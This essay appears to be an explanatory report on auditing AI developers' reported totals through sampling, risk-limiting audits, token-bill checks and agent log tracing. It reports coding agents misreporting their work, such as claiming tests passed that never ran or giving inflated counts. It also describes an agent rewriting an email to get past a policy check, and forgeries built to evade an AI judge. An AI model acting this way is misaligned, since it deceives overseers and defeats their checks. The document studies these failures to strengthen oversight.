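To test the formula, Bańka and Chudziak built artificial texts from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labeled as supported or unsupported by evidence. For each setting, they made 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable texts, simulated checking each text 20 times, and set p at 0.5. With two false claims in each unreliable text and five claims checked each time, the PVP fell from 0.820 for texts of 10 claims to 0.532 for texts of 80. A pass was therefore little evidence that a longer text was reliable, since it had a 50% chance of being reliable before the check.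 The share of texts that passed rose from 61% to 94% because the extra true claims made the two false ones harder to hit.

Checking more claims brings the PVP back up, but longer texts need more checks. A PVP of at least 0.8 takes 5 checks for a text with 10 claims and 40 for a text with 80. The PVP falls much less as texts get longer if the number of false claims also grows. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, it fell only from 0.819 to 0.761.

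Suppose the auditor of the 100,000-entry log thinks it equally likely that the log is perfect or that it has 1,000 false entries. By the formula, a clean sample of 299 raises the probability that the log is perfect from 50% to 95%. If the alternative is ten false entries, the probability rises only to 50.7%. A developer could exploit this by padding the log, for example by counting thousands of trivial, automatically approved steps as actions. False entries would then be a smaller share of the log, so the log would be more likely to pass, but passing would be weaker evidence that it is perfect.

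The weak point of the PVP is its inputs. Someone has to supply p and f, and the model assumes a text is either perfect or contains exactly f false claims. A log of 100,000 entries is almost never perfect, so it seems more useful to call a log reliable if its error rate is within the tolerance. Animal health officials have a similar problem when declaring a herd or a country free of an infection, because absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that officials choose a "design prevalence", the lowest infection rate they would expect if the disease were present, and test against that. The resulting "probability of freedom" is the same kind of quantity as the PVP.

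Bańka and Chudziak also assumed perfect checking. They used the dataset's labels as the verdicts, so every false claim in a sample was caught. They did this to separate the effect of sampling from the effect of bad checking, though both are present in a real audit. They did not test texts written by language models.

### Checkers that make mistakes

An auditor can examine a false entry without noticing that it is false. The PCAOB counts this as part of *nonsampling risk*, and notes that it would remain even if the auditor examined every item.

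If the checker recognizes a false entry with probability s, the chance of catching at least one becomes roughly 1 − (1 − s·k/N)^m. If s is 80% and 1% of the log is false, the chance that 299 checks find nothing rises from 5% to 9%. A clean sample of 299 then supports an upper bound of 1.25% false entries instead of 1%, and restoring the 1% bound takes 373 checks. Extra draws can't help with the large payments, because the auditor already examines all 40 and would still overlook a single unapproved one 20% of the time. Reducing that risk takes better evidence or a second checker.

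The formula also assumes that the checker's misses are independent. If the developer forged every false approval in the same way and the checker can't recognize that forgery, s is zero for all of them, and a larger sample doesn't help.

The same goes for a second reviewer with the blind spots of the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this for AI systems that audit other AI systems. A second reviewer adds the chance of catching a fault the first one missed. If each misses 20% of faults independently, the second catches 80% of what gets past the first. If each still misses 20% but both miss the same fault in 15% of cases, the second catches only 25% of what gets past the first. The paper multiplies this share by the chance that someone reports the fault and by a factor for the quality of the evidence. Its parameters are assumptions, not measurements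 of real systems.

Checkers can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of true entries would flag about three in a sample of 299, and even a sample from a perfect log would come out clean only 5% of the time. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test that wrongly flags 4% of healthy subjects, and calculates how many positives officials can allow while keeping 99% confidence that less than 1% of a region is infected. A region with no disease would pass only 8.7% of the time with 100 samples, and 93.2% of the time with 7,500. The usual solution is to recheck every positive. Meletis and colleagues note that when an infection is rare or absent, officials investigate each positive until they have confirmed or dismissed it, which is why the calculation can generally ignore false alarms.

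This matters for AI developers' logs because the checker may well be an AI model. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for that situation, though they applied it to language models' failure rates, not to logs. People first label a small set of responses to estimate how often the AI judge flags real failures (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags good responses (the false positive rate, FPR). The judge then labels a much larger set. If α is the highest acceptable failure rate, the model passes when the share of responses the judge flags is below FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α by a margin that allows for chance and for uncertainty in the two rates.

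At a tolerance of 1%, the margin is a serious obstacle. If the judge flags 80% of false entries and 2% of true ones, the threshold is 2.78%, while a perfect log would have 2% of its entries flagged. The gap is so narrow that people would have to check more than 850 true entries by hand to estimate the false positive rate well enough for a perfect log to have an even chance of passing. Without the judge, 298 clean checks by hand would have been enough.

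The same judge could be much more useful as a filter. Suppose it reads all 100,000 entries along with their evidence, and people recheck whatever it flags. If ten entries are false, people recheck about 2,000 entries and find eight of the ten on average. Random sampling needs 25,900 checks for a 95% chance of finding even one. But the filter works only if the judge's misses are independent. If a developer has tried its forgeries on the same model and kept only those that got through, the judge will miss all ten.

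## How does a sample test a reported total?

A sample of 299 entries with no false ones supports an upper bound of 1% on the share of false entries. But the developer reported a total of 80,000 approvals, and errors in opposite directions cancel in a total. The auditor therefore tests the total using each entry's overstatement, which is +1 for a false approval and −1 for a missed one. Across all entries, the overstatements add up to the error in the total.

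The test starts by assuming that the reported result is wrong, as in Stark's election audits. *RiLACS* (2021), a paper on the statistics of election audits, calls this assumption the "complementary null", and rejecting it is affirmative evidence for the result. For the approval log, the assumption is that the total is too high by more than the tolerance, which means the overstatements average more than 0.01 per entry. The auditor confirms the total of 80,000 only if the sample gives evidence that would occur at most 5% of the time if that assumption were true.

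This test covers only totals that are too high, which favor the developer. An auditor who also worries about undercounts can use the same sample to test a second hypothesis, that the total is more than 1,000 too low. The auditor can run both tests at the full 5%, because a total can't be both too high and too low.

If the evidence falls short, election officials draw more ballots. According to *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021), they can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot by hand. This can't increase the risk of confirming a wrong result, because the hand count replaces the reported result if the two differ. An unlucky sample can also lead to a full count when the reported result is correct. About fifteen US states now require or authorize audits of this kind, according to *Doing More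 With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025).

A full count may be less realistic for an agent log. Checking all 100,000 entries would take more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each. An auditor with a fixed budget could stop early and decline to confirm the total. That doesn't raise the risk either. Readers would know only that there was too little evidence to confirm the total, not that the total is wrong.

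### Comparing entries or polling actions

If the total is more than 1,000 too high, more than 1,000 entries, or over 1% of the log, must be false approvals. In a comparison audit, 299 checks without a discrepancy are therefore enough to confirm the total. Drawing only from the 80,000 entries marked "approved" would reduce this to 239 checks, since the other entries can't make the total too high.

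In a polling audit, which ignores the marks, the auditor must distinguish an approved share of 80% from one of 79%. In a sample of 299 actions, the approved share typically differs from the true share by 2.3 percentage points by chance, more than twice the one-point difference the auditor is trying to detect. To keep the risk at 5% and have an 80% chance of confirming a total that is exactly right, the auditor needs about 9,200 actions (or 10,100 if the auditor returns each action to the pool after drawing it). That is some 30 times as many as in the comparison audit.

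The difference arises because every comparison gives zero if the log is accurate, so a single false entry stands out. In a poll, about one action in five lacks approval even if the log is accurate, so the auditor needs a large sample to tell an extra 1% from chance variation.

The gap between the sample sizes for comparison and polling audits widens as the tolerance shrinks. In elections, the sample grows with 1/margin in a comparison audit and with 1/margin² in a polling audit (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*). In the approval log, the tolerance takes the place of the margin. Halving it to 500 approvals raises the comparison audit to 598 checks and the polling audit to about 28,600.

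A third method, batch comparison, checks subtotals. Election officials hand count every ballot in a few randomly chosen batches and compare the results with the machine's count for each batch. An auditor of AI agents could treat each day's approvals as a batch, and would only have to match daily totals, not single actions. This takes a lot of work because the auditor must check every item in each chosen batch. For Connecticut, with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, Fuller and colleagues cite estimates of about 1,200 ballots for a ballot-by-ballot comparison and more than 500,000 for a batch comparison.

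*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* recommends that people examining ballots in a comparison audit only write down what they see, and leave the comparison with the machine's record for later. This seems sensible for approvals too, because a checker who knows that the log lists an approval may read an ambiguous message as one.

### Finding the evidence for the right action

Sampling reduces the number of checks from 9,200 to 299 only if the auditor can match each entry to its own evidence. For entry 41,207, for example, the auditor must be able to find the evidence for that specific email.

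Election officials often can't do the equivalent. When voters feed their own ballots into a machine, the machine drops them into a bin in random order to protect secrecy. Even if it prints an identifier on each ballot, finding a particular one means reading half the batch on average. Fuller and colleagues instead propose drawing a paper ballot at random, reading its identifier, and looking up the machine's record. Likewise, an auditor could draw emails from a mail gateway and look up each one in the agent's log.

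This reversal creates a new way to cheat. Suppose 1,001 unapproved emails all carry the same identifier, and the log has one entry for it, correctly marked "not approved". The log can then contain 1,000 invented entries marked "approved", under identifiers that belong to no email. The number of entries still equals the number of emails, and every email the auditor draws agrees with its entry. But the total for approved emails is 1,000 too high.

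Fuller and colleagues therefore add a second test, which looks for blank or repeated identifiers among the sampled ballots. Unlike in other audits, the sample must then grow with the number of ballots cast, but only with its square root. They calculate that for an average congressional district of 354,000 ballots and margins between 0.5% and 1%, their method still needs over 77% fewer ballots than polling. An auditor who has the gateway's whole list in digital form has an easier task, because a computer can search all of it for repeats.

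Sometimes the auditor can match a group of entries to a group of actions, but not each entry to its action. For such groups, *MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, compares each ballot with a substitute record, chosen so that the substitutes add up to the same totals as the real records. In the approval log, if a group has 1,000 actions and 800 approval marks, the auditor could give every action in it the value 0.8. An approved action then has an overstatement of −0.2 and an unapproved one has 0.8, and these average zero across the group if 800 of the actions were in fact approved.

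The substitutes let the auditor include the group, but they bring back the noise because every comparison now shows a discrepancy. If the whole log consisted of such groups, each with about 80% approvals, the auditor would need roughly as many checks as in a poll.

### Checking as a series of bets

A sample of 299 is enough only if every checked entry is correct. An auditor who allows for one false approval must plan 473 checks from the start. If the auditor instead checks 299 entries, finds one false approval, and only then extends the sample to 473, the total gets two chances to pass. When exactly 1% of the entries are false approvals and no entry misses an approval, the total then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that rate.

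Sequential tests allow the auditor to look at the result after every entry and decide whether to continue. The easiest way to understand them is as a series of bets with play money. The auditor starts with 1 unit and bets, before each draw, that the total is within the tolerance. After the check, the auditor multiplies the money by

1 + λ(0.01 − o),

where o is the entry's overstatement, 0.01 is the tolerance per entry and λ is the stake. If the total is too high by more than the tolerance, o averages more than 0.01, and the bets lose money on average. If the total is right, the money tends to grow. The auditor confirms the total once it reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit. With a risk limit of 5%, that is 20 units.

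The risk stays at 5% because the bets are unfavorable when the total is wrong. If 1,000 auditors test the same wrong total, starting with 1,000 units between them, on average they can't end up with more than 1,000 units. If each auditor stops on reaching 20 units, then on average no more than 50 of them, or 5%, can reach that amount. This result, called *Ville's inequality*, applies however long the auditors bet and however often they check their results.

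The stake determines how the auditor's money responds to errors. In these figures, each entry goes back into the log after its draw:

| Stake λ | Correct entry | False approval | Missed approval | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one false approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | × 1.010 | × 0 | × 2.02 | 299 | full count |
| 0.9 | × 1.009 | × 0.109 | × 1.909 | 335 | 583 |
| 0.5 | × 1.005 | × 0.505 | × 1.505 | 601 | 739 |

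The top row is the earlier comparison audit. It uses the highest possible stake, 1/0.99, and 299 correct entries take the auditor just past 20 units. But one false approval loses all the auditor's money, and then only a full count can confirm the total. A stake of 0.9 needs 36 more checks if there are no errors, but it leaves the auditor some money after a false approval. If one entry in 1,000 is a false approval, an auditor using this stake confirms the total after about 450 checks on average. The auditor can also change the stake during the audit, as long as each stake is fixed before the next draw.

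Ek and colleagues explain that changing one record in an election can shift the margin by two votes, if the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) describes a comparison audit in which this two-vote error weakens the evidence for the reported outcome more than a one-vote overstatement does.

### Entries that carry amounts

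Each approval adds one to a total, but entries in a billing log vary widely in size. If one entry among 100,000 accounts for 5% of a bill, a random sample of 299 entries has only a 0.3% chance of including it.

The remedy is *monetary unit sampling*, Stringer's idea of sampling dollars instead of accounts. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes for audits of federal agencies, includes it among the standard methods. The same works for tokens. Suppose a bill for one million tokens covers four jobs:

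| Job | Tokens billed | Position in the bill | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 1 to 500,000 | 50% |
| B | 300,000 | 500,001 to 800,000 | 30% |
| C | 150,000 | 800,001 to 950,000 | 15% |
| D | 50,000 | 950,001 to 1,000,000 | 5% |

The auditor draws a random number between 1 and 1,000,000 and gets 620,417. The token with that number belongs to job B, so the auditor checks all of job B and finds that it used only 240,000 tokens. The bill overstates the job by 60,000 tokens, or 20% of its recorded size. If the other three jobs are correct, the auditor finds a 20% error in 30% of draws and no error in the rest, so the average error is 6%. Six percent of 1,000,000 tokens is 60,000, which equals the overcharge.

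On a large bill, 299 clean draws support an upper bound of 1% on the overbilled share of the tokens, whether the bill has a thousand entries or a million. The method suits overbilling because an entry can be overstated by at most its recorded amount. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that election auditors use the same principle when they choose batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each batch could contain. In both fields, most errors are zero or small but a few can be very large, which makes standard statistical approximations unreliable.

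If the sample contains errors, the auditor calculates a projected misstatement and an upper limit that allows for sampling error. GAO auditors use the projection to propose a correction to management, and the upper limit to judge how much error could remain.

The method is much weaker at detecting understatement. If a job used 500,000 tokens but the log records 5,000, the job's chance of being selected is a hundredth of what it should be. If the log leaves the job out, it can't be selected. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to commercial audit software, says the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements, fewer than about 5% of items are wrong and none has a value of zero. The method therefore suits a provider that bills by the token, which has a reason to overstate, but is less suited to a developer that wants its computing use to look small.

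An auditor needs a source other than the reported entries to find understated amounts or omitted entries. For bills that a company left out of its accounts, GAO suggests checking payments made after the end of the year and unpaid invoices on hand.

#### Estimating the misstated share

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines monetary unit sampling with betting in a method called a risk-limiting financial audit. The method estimates what fraction of the recorded money is misstated, giving a range of a chosen width (such as five percentage points) with a chosen confidence (such as 95%). An election audit instead tests one reported result.

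The auditor plays many games at once, one for each possible percentage of the money that is misstated. In one game the auditor bets against the claim that 1% is misstated, in another against 2%, and so on. Each checked transaction updates all the games. When the auditor's money in a game reaches 20 units, the auditor rules out that percentage. The remaining percentages form an interval, and the auditor stops once it is narrow enough.

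The auditor can also narrow the interval by logic, because the misstated fraction must be at least the fraction already found to be misstated, and at most that plus the fraction still unchecked. This helps most when a few transactions hold most of the money, since checking each large one removes a lot of uncertainty.

In simulations that required a 95% confidence interval five points wide, an auditor who sampled all transactions with equal probability and didn't use the logical bounds had to check every transaction. Sampling in proportion to recorded value substantially reduced the number of checks. One reason is that with equal probabilities, a single large transaction could change the estimate greatly, so the auditor must keep the bets used to compute the interval small.

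Shekhar and colleagues focused on auditors who have an AI system that predicts which transactions are wrong. An auditor who knows how accurate the predictions are can sample suspicious transactions more often. If the accuracy is unknown, the auditor can still use the predictions to reduce the noise in the estimate, with a method that uses the checked transactions to decide how much weight to give them and gives useless predictions little. In both cases, the confidence level doesn't depend on the AI being right. An auditor of agent logs could use an AI judge in the same way, although Shekhar and colleagues tested the method only on financial-style data.

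They also assume that each transaction is misstated by between 0% and 100% of its recorded value. That holds for sales that never happened, but not for a job recorded at a hundredth of its real size, where the error is 99 times the recorded value.

### Bills for tokens

Token bills are one of the few AI figures that researchers have tried to check from outside. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, studied ten commercial gateways, which resell access to several developers' models through a single account. They sent each gateway the same prompts and compared the charge with the expected cost, which they calculated by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind (input, cached input and output) by the published price for that kind and adding the results. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the expected amount,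 and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

The expected cost was based on the token counts the gateways reported, so a matching charge shows only that a gateway multiplied correctly. One of the eight reported 365,097 output tokens and charged exactly for that number, but Lin and colleagues got 201,060 when they sent the prompts directly to the model's developer. The gateway may have returned longer answers, served another model or inflated the count, and the price check can't show which.

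*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test of the reported token count for cases in which the customer can see the text. The customer can't verify the count from the text alone, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, a model might write "Morocco" as one token, and the provider could bill for three ("Mor", "oc" and "co").

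The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each response, the auditor compares the reported number of tokens with the average number the model would use to write exactly that text. The difference, E, averages zero if the provider is honest and more than zero if it inflates its counts.

#### Estimating the honest length

The average is the difficult part to find. The auditor has the model generate the same text again, letting it pick only tokens that match the next part of the original text at each step. Without this constraint, the model would almost certainly write something else. The method requires the model's *next-token probabilities*, the probability it assigns to every possible token at each step. The auditor repeats this several times (seven on average in the experiments) to get several ways of dividing the text into tokens, each with its own length.

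A plain average of these lengths would be slightly off, because the constraint distorts how often each division comes up. The auditor corrects for this by weighting each length by the division's probability under the unconstrained model, divided by its probability under the constraint. Even this weighted average has a small bias when there are only a few repetitions. To remove it, the auditor makes the number of repetitions random and calculates

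Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) / P(K ≥ k).

Here Rₖ is the weighted average after k repetitions (R₀ = 0), and K is the random number of repetitions. The sum runs from k = 1 to K. Later repetitions happen less often, so the sum gives their contributions more weight when they do happen. Averaged over many runs, the result equals the true average length.

#### The bets and the results

The auditor again starts with 1 unit, and after each response multiplies the money M by 1 + λE:

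M → M × (1 + λE).

The auditor flags the provider if M exceeds 1/α, which is again 20 when α is 0.05. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, so by Ville's inequality the auditor wrongly flags it at most 5% of the time. The stake λ has to be small enough that M can't become negative when an honest response uses unusually few tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues set λ separately for each model from 400 honest responses, getting 0.07 for the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

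If the provider added exactly one token to every response and nothing else varied, M would grow by 7% with each response and pass 20 after 45 responses. With three extra tokens per response, 16 responses would be enough. Real responses vary in length, which makes the number needed less predictable. In the experiments, the auditor needed fewer than about 70 responses to catch providers that added up to three tokens per response. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each of three honest providers.

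These providers were simulated using small open models. The test also requires access to the next-token probabilities, which a provider of a proprietary model would have to grant, perhaps because a regulator demands it. Approximate probabilities worked about as well in practice, though without the mathematical guarantee. The auditor can use old bills that customers saved, so a provider can't escape detection by becoming honest once the audit starts.

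#### A test that presumes honesty

The token audit's bets look the same as those in the comparison audit, but the auditor starts from the opposite assumption. In the approval audit, the auditor assumes that the total is wrong, and reaching 20 units confirms the total. In the token audit, the auditor assumes that the provider is honest, and reaching 20 units means an accusation. The 5% therefore limits the chance of accusing an honest provider but not the chance of missing a dishonest one, so the absence of an alarm doesn't confirm a bill.

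If a provider added one token to every tenth response, M would grow by at most 0.7% per response on average at a stake of 0.07. It would take about 430 responses to reach 20, even without random variation. Artola Velasco and colleagues stopped their audits after 100 responses. They prove that the auditor eventually catches any fixed policy of overbilling if the stake shrinks suitably over time, but catching a small overcharge could take a very long time.

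To confirm a bill, the auditor would have to assume the opposite, for instance that the provider adds at least half a token per response on average, and bet against that assumption. This seems feasible, but the auditor would have to keep the stake low enough to avoid losing everything on honest responses that happen to use far more tokens than expected.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that providers could pass token audits with inflated counts because they supplied the evidence themselves.

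### A fairness audit with the election rule

A Princeton senior thesis, *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), applies risk-limiting audits to AI systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job. The auditor tests the claim that a system satisfies the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The auditor keeps sampling decisions and can stop early if the system turns out to be fair.

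On employment data collected for New York City's Local Law 144, the audits detected every violation. But with several groups to compare, the auditor had to sample 66% of the data on average before confirming that a system was fair, which is only modestly less than checking all of it. The sample was probably this large because the auditor estimates rates, as in a poll, instead of checking a record of each decision against the truth. It may also be because the rule compares groups with each other, so the auditor needs enough people from even the smallest one.

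### Errors that cancel

A confirmed total comes with an aggregate guarantee, which covers the sum and nothing smaller. Suppose two teams' agents produced all the approvals in the log:

| Team | Reported approvals | Actual approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Email | 60,000 | 63,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The payments team's entries include 3,000 false approvals, and the email team's entries miss 3,000 real ones. The total is exactly right, although 6% of the log is wrong and the payments figure is badly inflated. *MERGE* calls two sets of records "overstatement net equivalent" if their individual entries differ but their totals are the same. The developer's log and a truthful log would be equivalent in this sense, so even an auditor who checked every entry would have to confirm the total of 80,000.

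Sampling leads to the same verdict, but more slowly. False approvals reduce the auditor's money and missed ones increase it, so the auditor has to bet cautiously. With the best fixed stake, about 0.17, confirming the total takes about 3,600 checks on average, instead of 299. By then the auditor has found about 110 false approvals and as many missed ones. The auditor should publish both error counts with the verdict, because "total confirmed" alone would leave out the most important finding.

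The auditor can also run a stricter test. Ek and colleagues describe election audits that count every mismatch between record and ballot, whichever candidate it helps. To apply this test to the log, the auditor would have to show that no more than 1,000 entries are wrong, counting errors in both directions. If so, the total is within the tolerance, and no team's subtotal is off by more than 1,000. The log above, with 6,000 wrong entries, would almost certainly fail.

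If all 299 sampled entries are correct, the stricter test requires no extra checking, because the same sample supports both conclusions. Once errors appear, the stricter test can require more. For example, a log with 600 false approvals and 500 missed ones has 1,100 mismatches, though its total is only 100 too high, so an auditor who counts mismatches should end up checking everything. In simulated elections, Ek and colleagues found that the extra work was small when mismatches were rare, but could be very large when many of the errors were harmless to the outcome.

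A reader who cares about one small team still needs a separate test of that team's subtotal, but testing several figures can raise the chance of confirming a wrong one above 5%. In election audits, officials often have to establish several claims, such as that the winner beat each of the other candidates. They test each claim at the full risk limit and stop only when all have passed. If any claim is false, the chance that all pass is still at most 5%. The same limit applies to a developer's figures if the auditor confirms them only as a complete set, but not if the auditor publishes whichever figures pass. If a developer reports 20 wrong totals and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one is confirmed is 64%.

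## How is a reported total traced to entries in a log?

Before drawing a sample, an auditor has to establish what the 80,000 counts and which log entries it adds up, because the tests of a total depend on both. That means defining the unit, the period and the counting rule, recomputing the total from the whole log, and making sure that each entry holds enough information to classify the action behind it.

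### One approval or fifty

Suppose an employee approves a list of 50 outgoing emails with one click. The click adds 50 to the reported total if the total counts approved emails, and 1 if it counts approval decisions. Either rule is reasonable, but if employees approve 20,000 emails individually and 1,200 batches of 50, the total is 80,000 under the first rule and 21,200 under the second. A developer that switched from the first rule to the second between quarters could report a 73.5% drop even if approval activity hadn't changed.

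The running example counts approved actions, so one approval for a batch of 50 emails counts as 50. The auditor should therefore sample actions rather than approval records. If 21 of the batch approvals are invalid, perhaps because the emails had already gone out, the total is 1,050 too high, which exceeds the tolerance. A random sample of 299 actions includes at least one of those emails 96% of the time. A random sample of 299 approval records includes at least one of the invalid batch approvals only 26% of the time, because a batch approval is no more likely to be selected than an approval for a single email. An auditor who has only the approval records can make each record's chance of selection proportional to the number of emails it covers, as in monetary unit sampling.

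There also needs to be a rule for which period an entry belongs to. An email that someone approved on June 30 and the agent sent on July 1 could count toward either quarter, or toward both if the developer counts approvals by the approval date and actions by the sending date.

In agents' logs, text that software inserted can occupy the same slot as text a user typed, so a count of human turns needs a rule for which entries came from a person. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on coding agents that speed up low-level programs, counts a user message as a human turn only if it isn't a tool's output, a system reminder or text from an automatic script. An auditor who didn't exclude these could count a script's "continue" as a human approval.

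### Recomputing the total

Once the rule is fixed, the auditor applies it to all 100,000 entries, preferably with a program that the developer didn't write, and compares the result with the published figure.

Social media companies provide a precedent on a much larger scale. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish content moderation totals and file a record of each decision in a public database. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, checked whether Instagram's totals matched the sums of their own categories and compared the reports with the database. In the first report, the listed categories fell 71.4 million short of the total of 76.3 million removals. The total is labelled as including "other violations", so the arithmetic may be right, but a reader can't tell what most of the removals were. Spam might explain much of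 the gap, since it has no row in the first report and accounts for 29.6 million of the 37 million removals in the second. EU rules require totals to equal the sum of their categories, without double-counting.

The EU later introduced standard templates for these reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in the new format with 630 million database records from eight platforms. Some platforms still gave contradictory information because they used different procedures for the report and the database.

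The templates also didn't settle how to count users. Their shared format makes totals easier to compare by computer, but companies can still count different things. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even with every business and a month's foreign tourists added, the country had fewer than 29 million possible users. Under the law, companies should count someone who uses both the app and the website only once. Google blamed possible overcounting on privacy limits that keep it from tracking people across devices, although the figures were for signed-in users.

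### Duplicates, retries and sub-agents

The number of lines in an agent's log often differs from the number of actions the agent took. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on splitting text into tokens faster, describes the problems its researchers had counting calls to language models in the logs of two kinds of coding agent. Both kinds of log split single calls into several records. On one machine, 22,274 records represented 9,987 calls, and 62,090 represented 40,741. One kind of log also copied a session's history into the new file whenever a user resumed or branched the session. These copies made up 14.7% of the calls the researchers had extracted. The researchers removed runs of six or more calls with identical token counts if other signs also pointed to copying, and disclosed that about 0.8% of the records in the other kind of log were probably still duplicates.

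Counting lines can also undercount tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run a command, edit a file or use some other tool. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, one log entry can contain several calls.

Identifiers solve most of the problem of tracing a total to log entries. *Ask, Don't Equip* uses identifiers to count each tool call once, even if the call appears again in a later summary of the session. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a log format in which a tool call and its result share an identifier, so nobody mistakes them for two actions.

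Without identifiers, the auditor has to guess from the contents which entries are repeats. *ClawTrace* (2026) flagged tool calls as repeats when their text was at least 80% similar. This rule found roughly 80% of the repeats and missed the rest, including one pair of exact duplicates. In the approval log, the same rule could also treat 50 separate emails as repeats because they differ only in the recipient's name.

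Retries need a counting rule because an attempt isn't always an action. If a mail server rejects an email and the agent sends it again, the agent made two attempts but sent one email. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry may pay the bill twice, which is two actions. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each record include a status and a retry number, which would help tell these cases apart.

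The retry may also differ from the original. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether this was an ordinary approval or a way around the policy. According to the paper, current logs rarely identify retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

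Agents also delegate work to *sub-agents*, helper agents whose activity may be recorded in separate files. Whether to merge their records depends on what is being counted. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how many files agents read in a review, so it added the sub-agents' records to the main log and counted each file once, even if several agents had read it. For external actions, it makes sense to count every instance, because two sub-agents that send the same email have sent two emails. Either way, the auditor needs to know which sub-agents belong to which session. The format in *Agentic process evidence* has an optional field for the parent session.

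A program that traces totals to log entries for one product may not work for another. According to *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, the logs of Claude Code and Codex differ in how they structure events and count tokens, and only one of them reports reasoning tokens separately.

### Fields an entry must contain

An entry can be unique and accurate and still say too little to classify the action. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database. The log shows that the call took place, but not what the agent asked for or what data came back. They propose two measures that separate a missing entry from an empty one:

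- *Action Coverage Rate* is the share of relevant actions for which the log has any information at all.
- *Record Fidelity* is the average share of the needed fields that the log contains, taken over the actions that it covers.

If reconstructing the database call takes four fields (the tool, the time, the query and the result) and the log has only the first two, coverage for that call is 1 and fidelity is 0.5.

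Because fidelity is an average, it can hide the gap that matters most. Suppose six fields are needed to check an approval, including the number of the permission that a person granted:

| Log | Missing fields | Record Fidelity | Entries the auditor can classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The permission number, in every entry | 0.83 | 0% |
| B | Five of the six fields, in a fifth of the entries | 0.83 | 80% |

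Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agents followed the rule, however many events the log contains. This applies to log A, so a larger sample would not help there. The auditor can discover the problem before drawing the sample by comparing the log's format with the counting rule. In log B, a sample of 299 would contain about 60 entries that the auditor can't classify. Like entries that the developer doesn't open, these should count as failures unless other evidence settles them.

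Nian and colleagues haven't measured either rate on a deployed system, and they don't say how high either needs to be. Coverage is harder to calculate because its denominator includes actions that were never logged.

### Why an agent's summary can't replace the log

Going through a log is slow, and agents usually finish a task with a short message about what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) tested how much of the work these messages convey. The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. A language model split each final message into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

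In the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, the agent's final message mentioned an average of 9.4% of its actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. But the messages were also a poor guide to the remaining actions. A model that saw only the message scored an average of 0.20 when reconstructing how many actions of each type the agent had taken, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The messages omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

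The messages also drifted toward the agents' plans. On average, agents dropped 28% of their planned steps. When an agent followed its plan, its message tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that this finding concerns the types and order of actions, and doesn't show that the agents intended to mislead or that the outcomes they reported were wrong. Still, an auditor who counted actions from the messages could count some that the agents had only planned.

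The totals in some messages also couldn't be confirmed from the log. The agent had supposedly "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests", but the log showed a handful of edits and a commit (a saved set of changes). The totals may still be right, because a single command can change many files. In other cases, the agent reported that all tests had passed when the log showed no test run.

Sometimes a log is enough to establish the correct total. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that added four to-do files to an existing six, making 10, but reported a total of 14. Of the 435 reports they checked from the same collection, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

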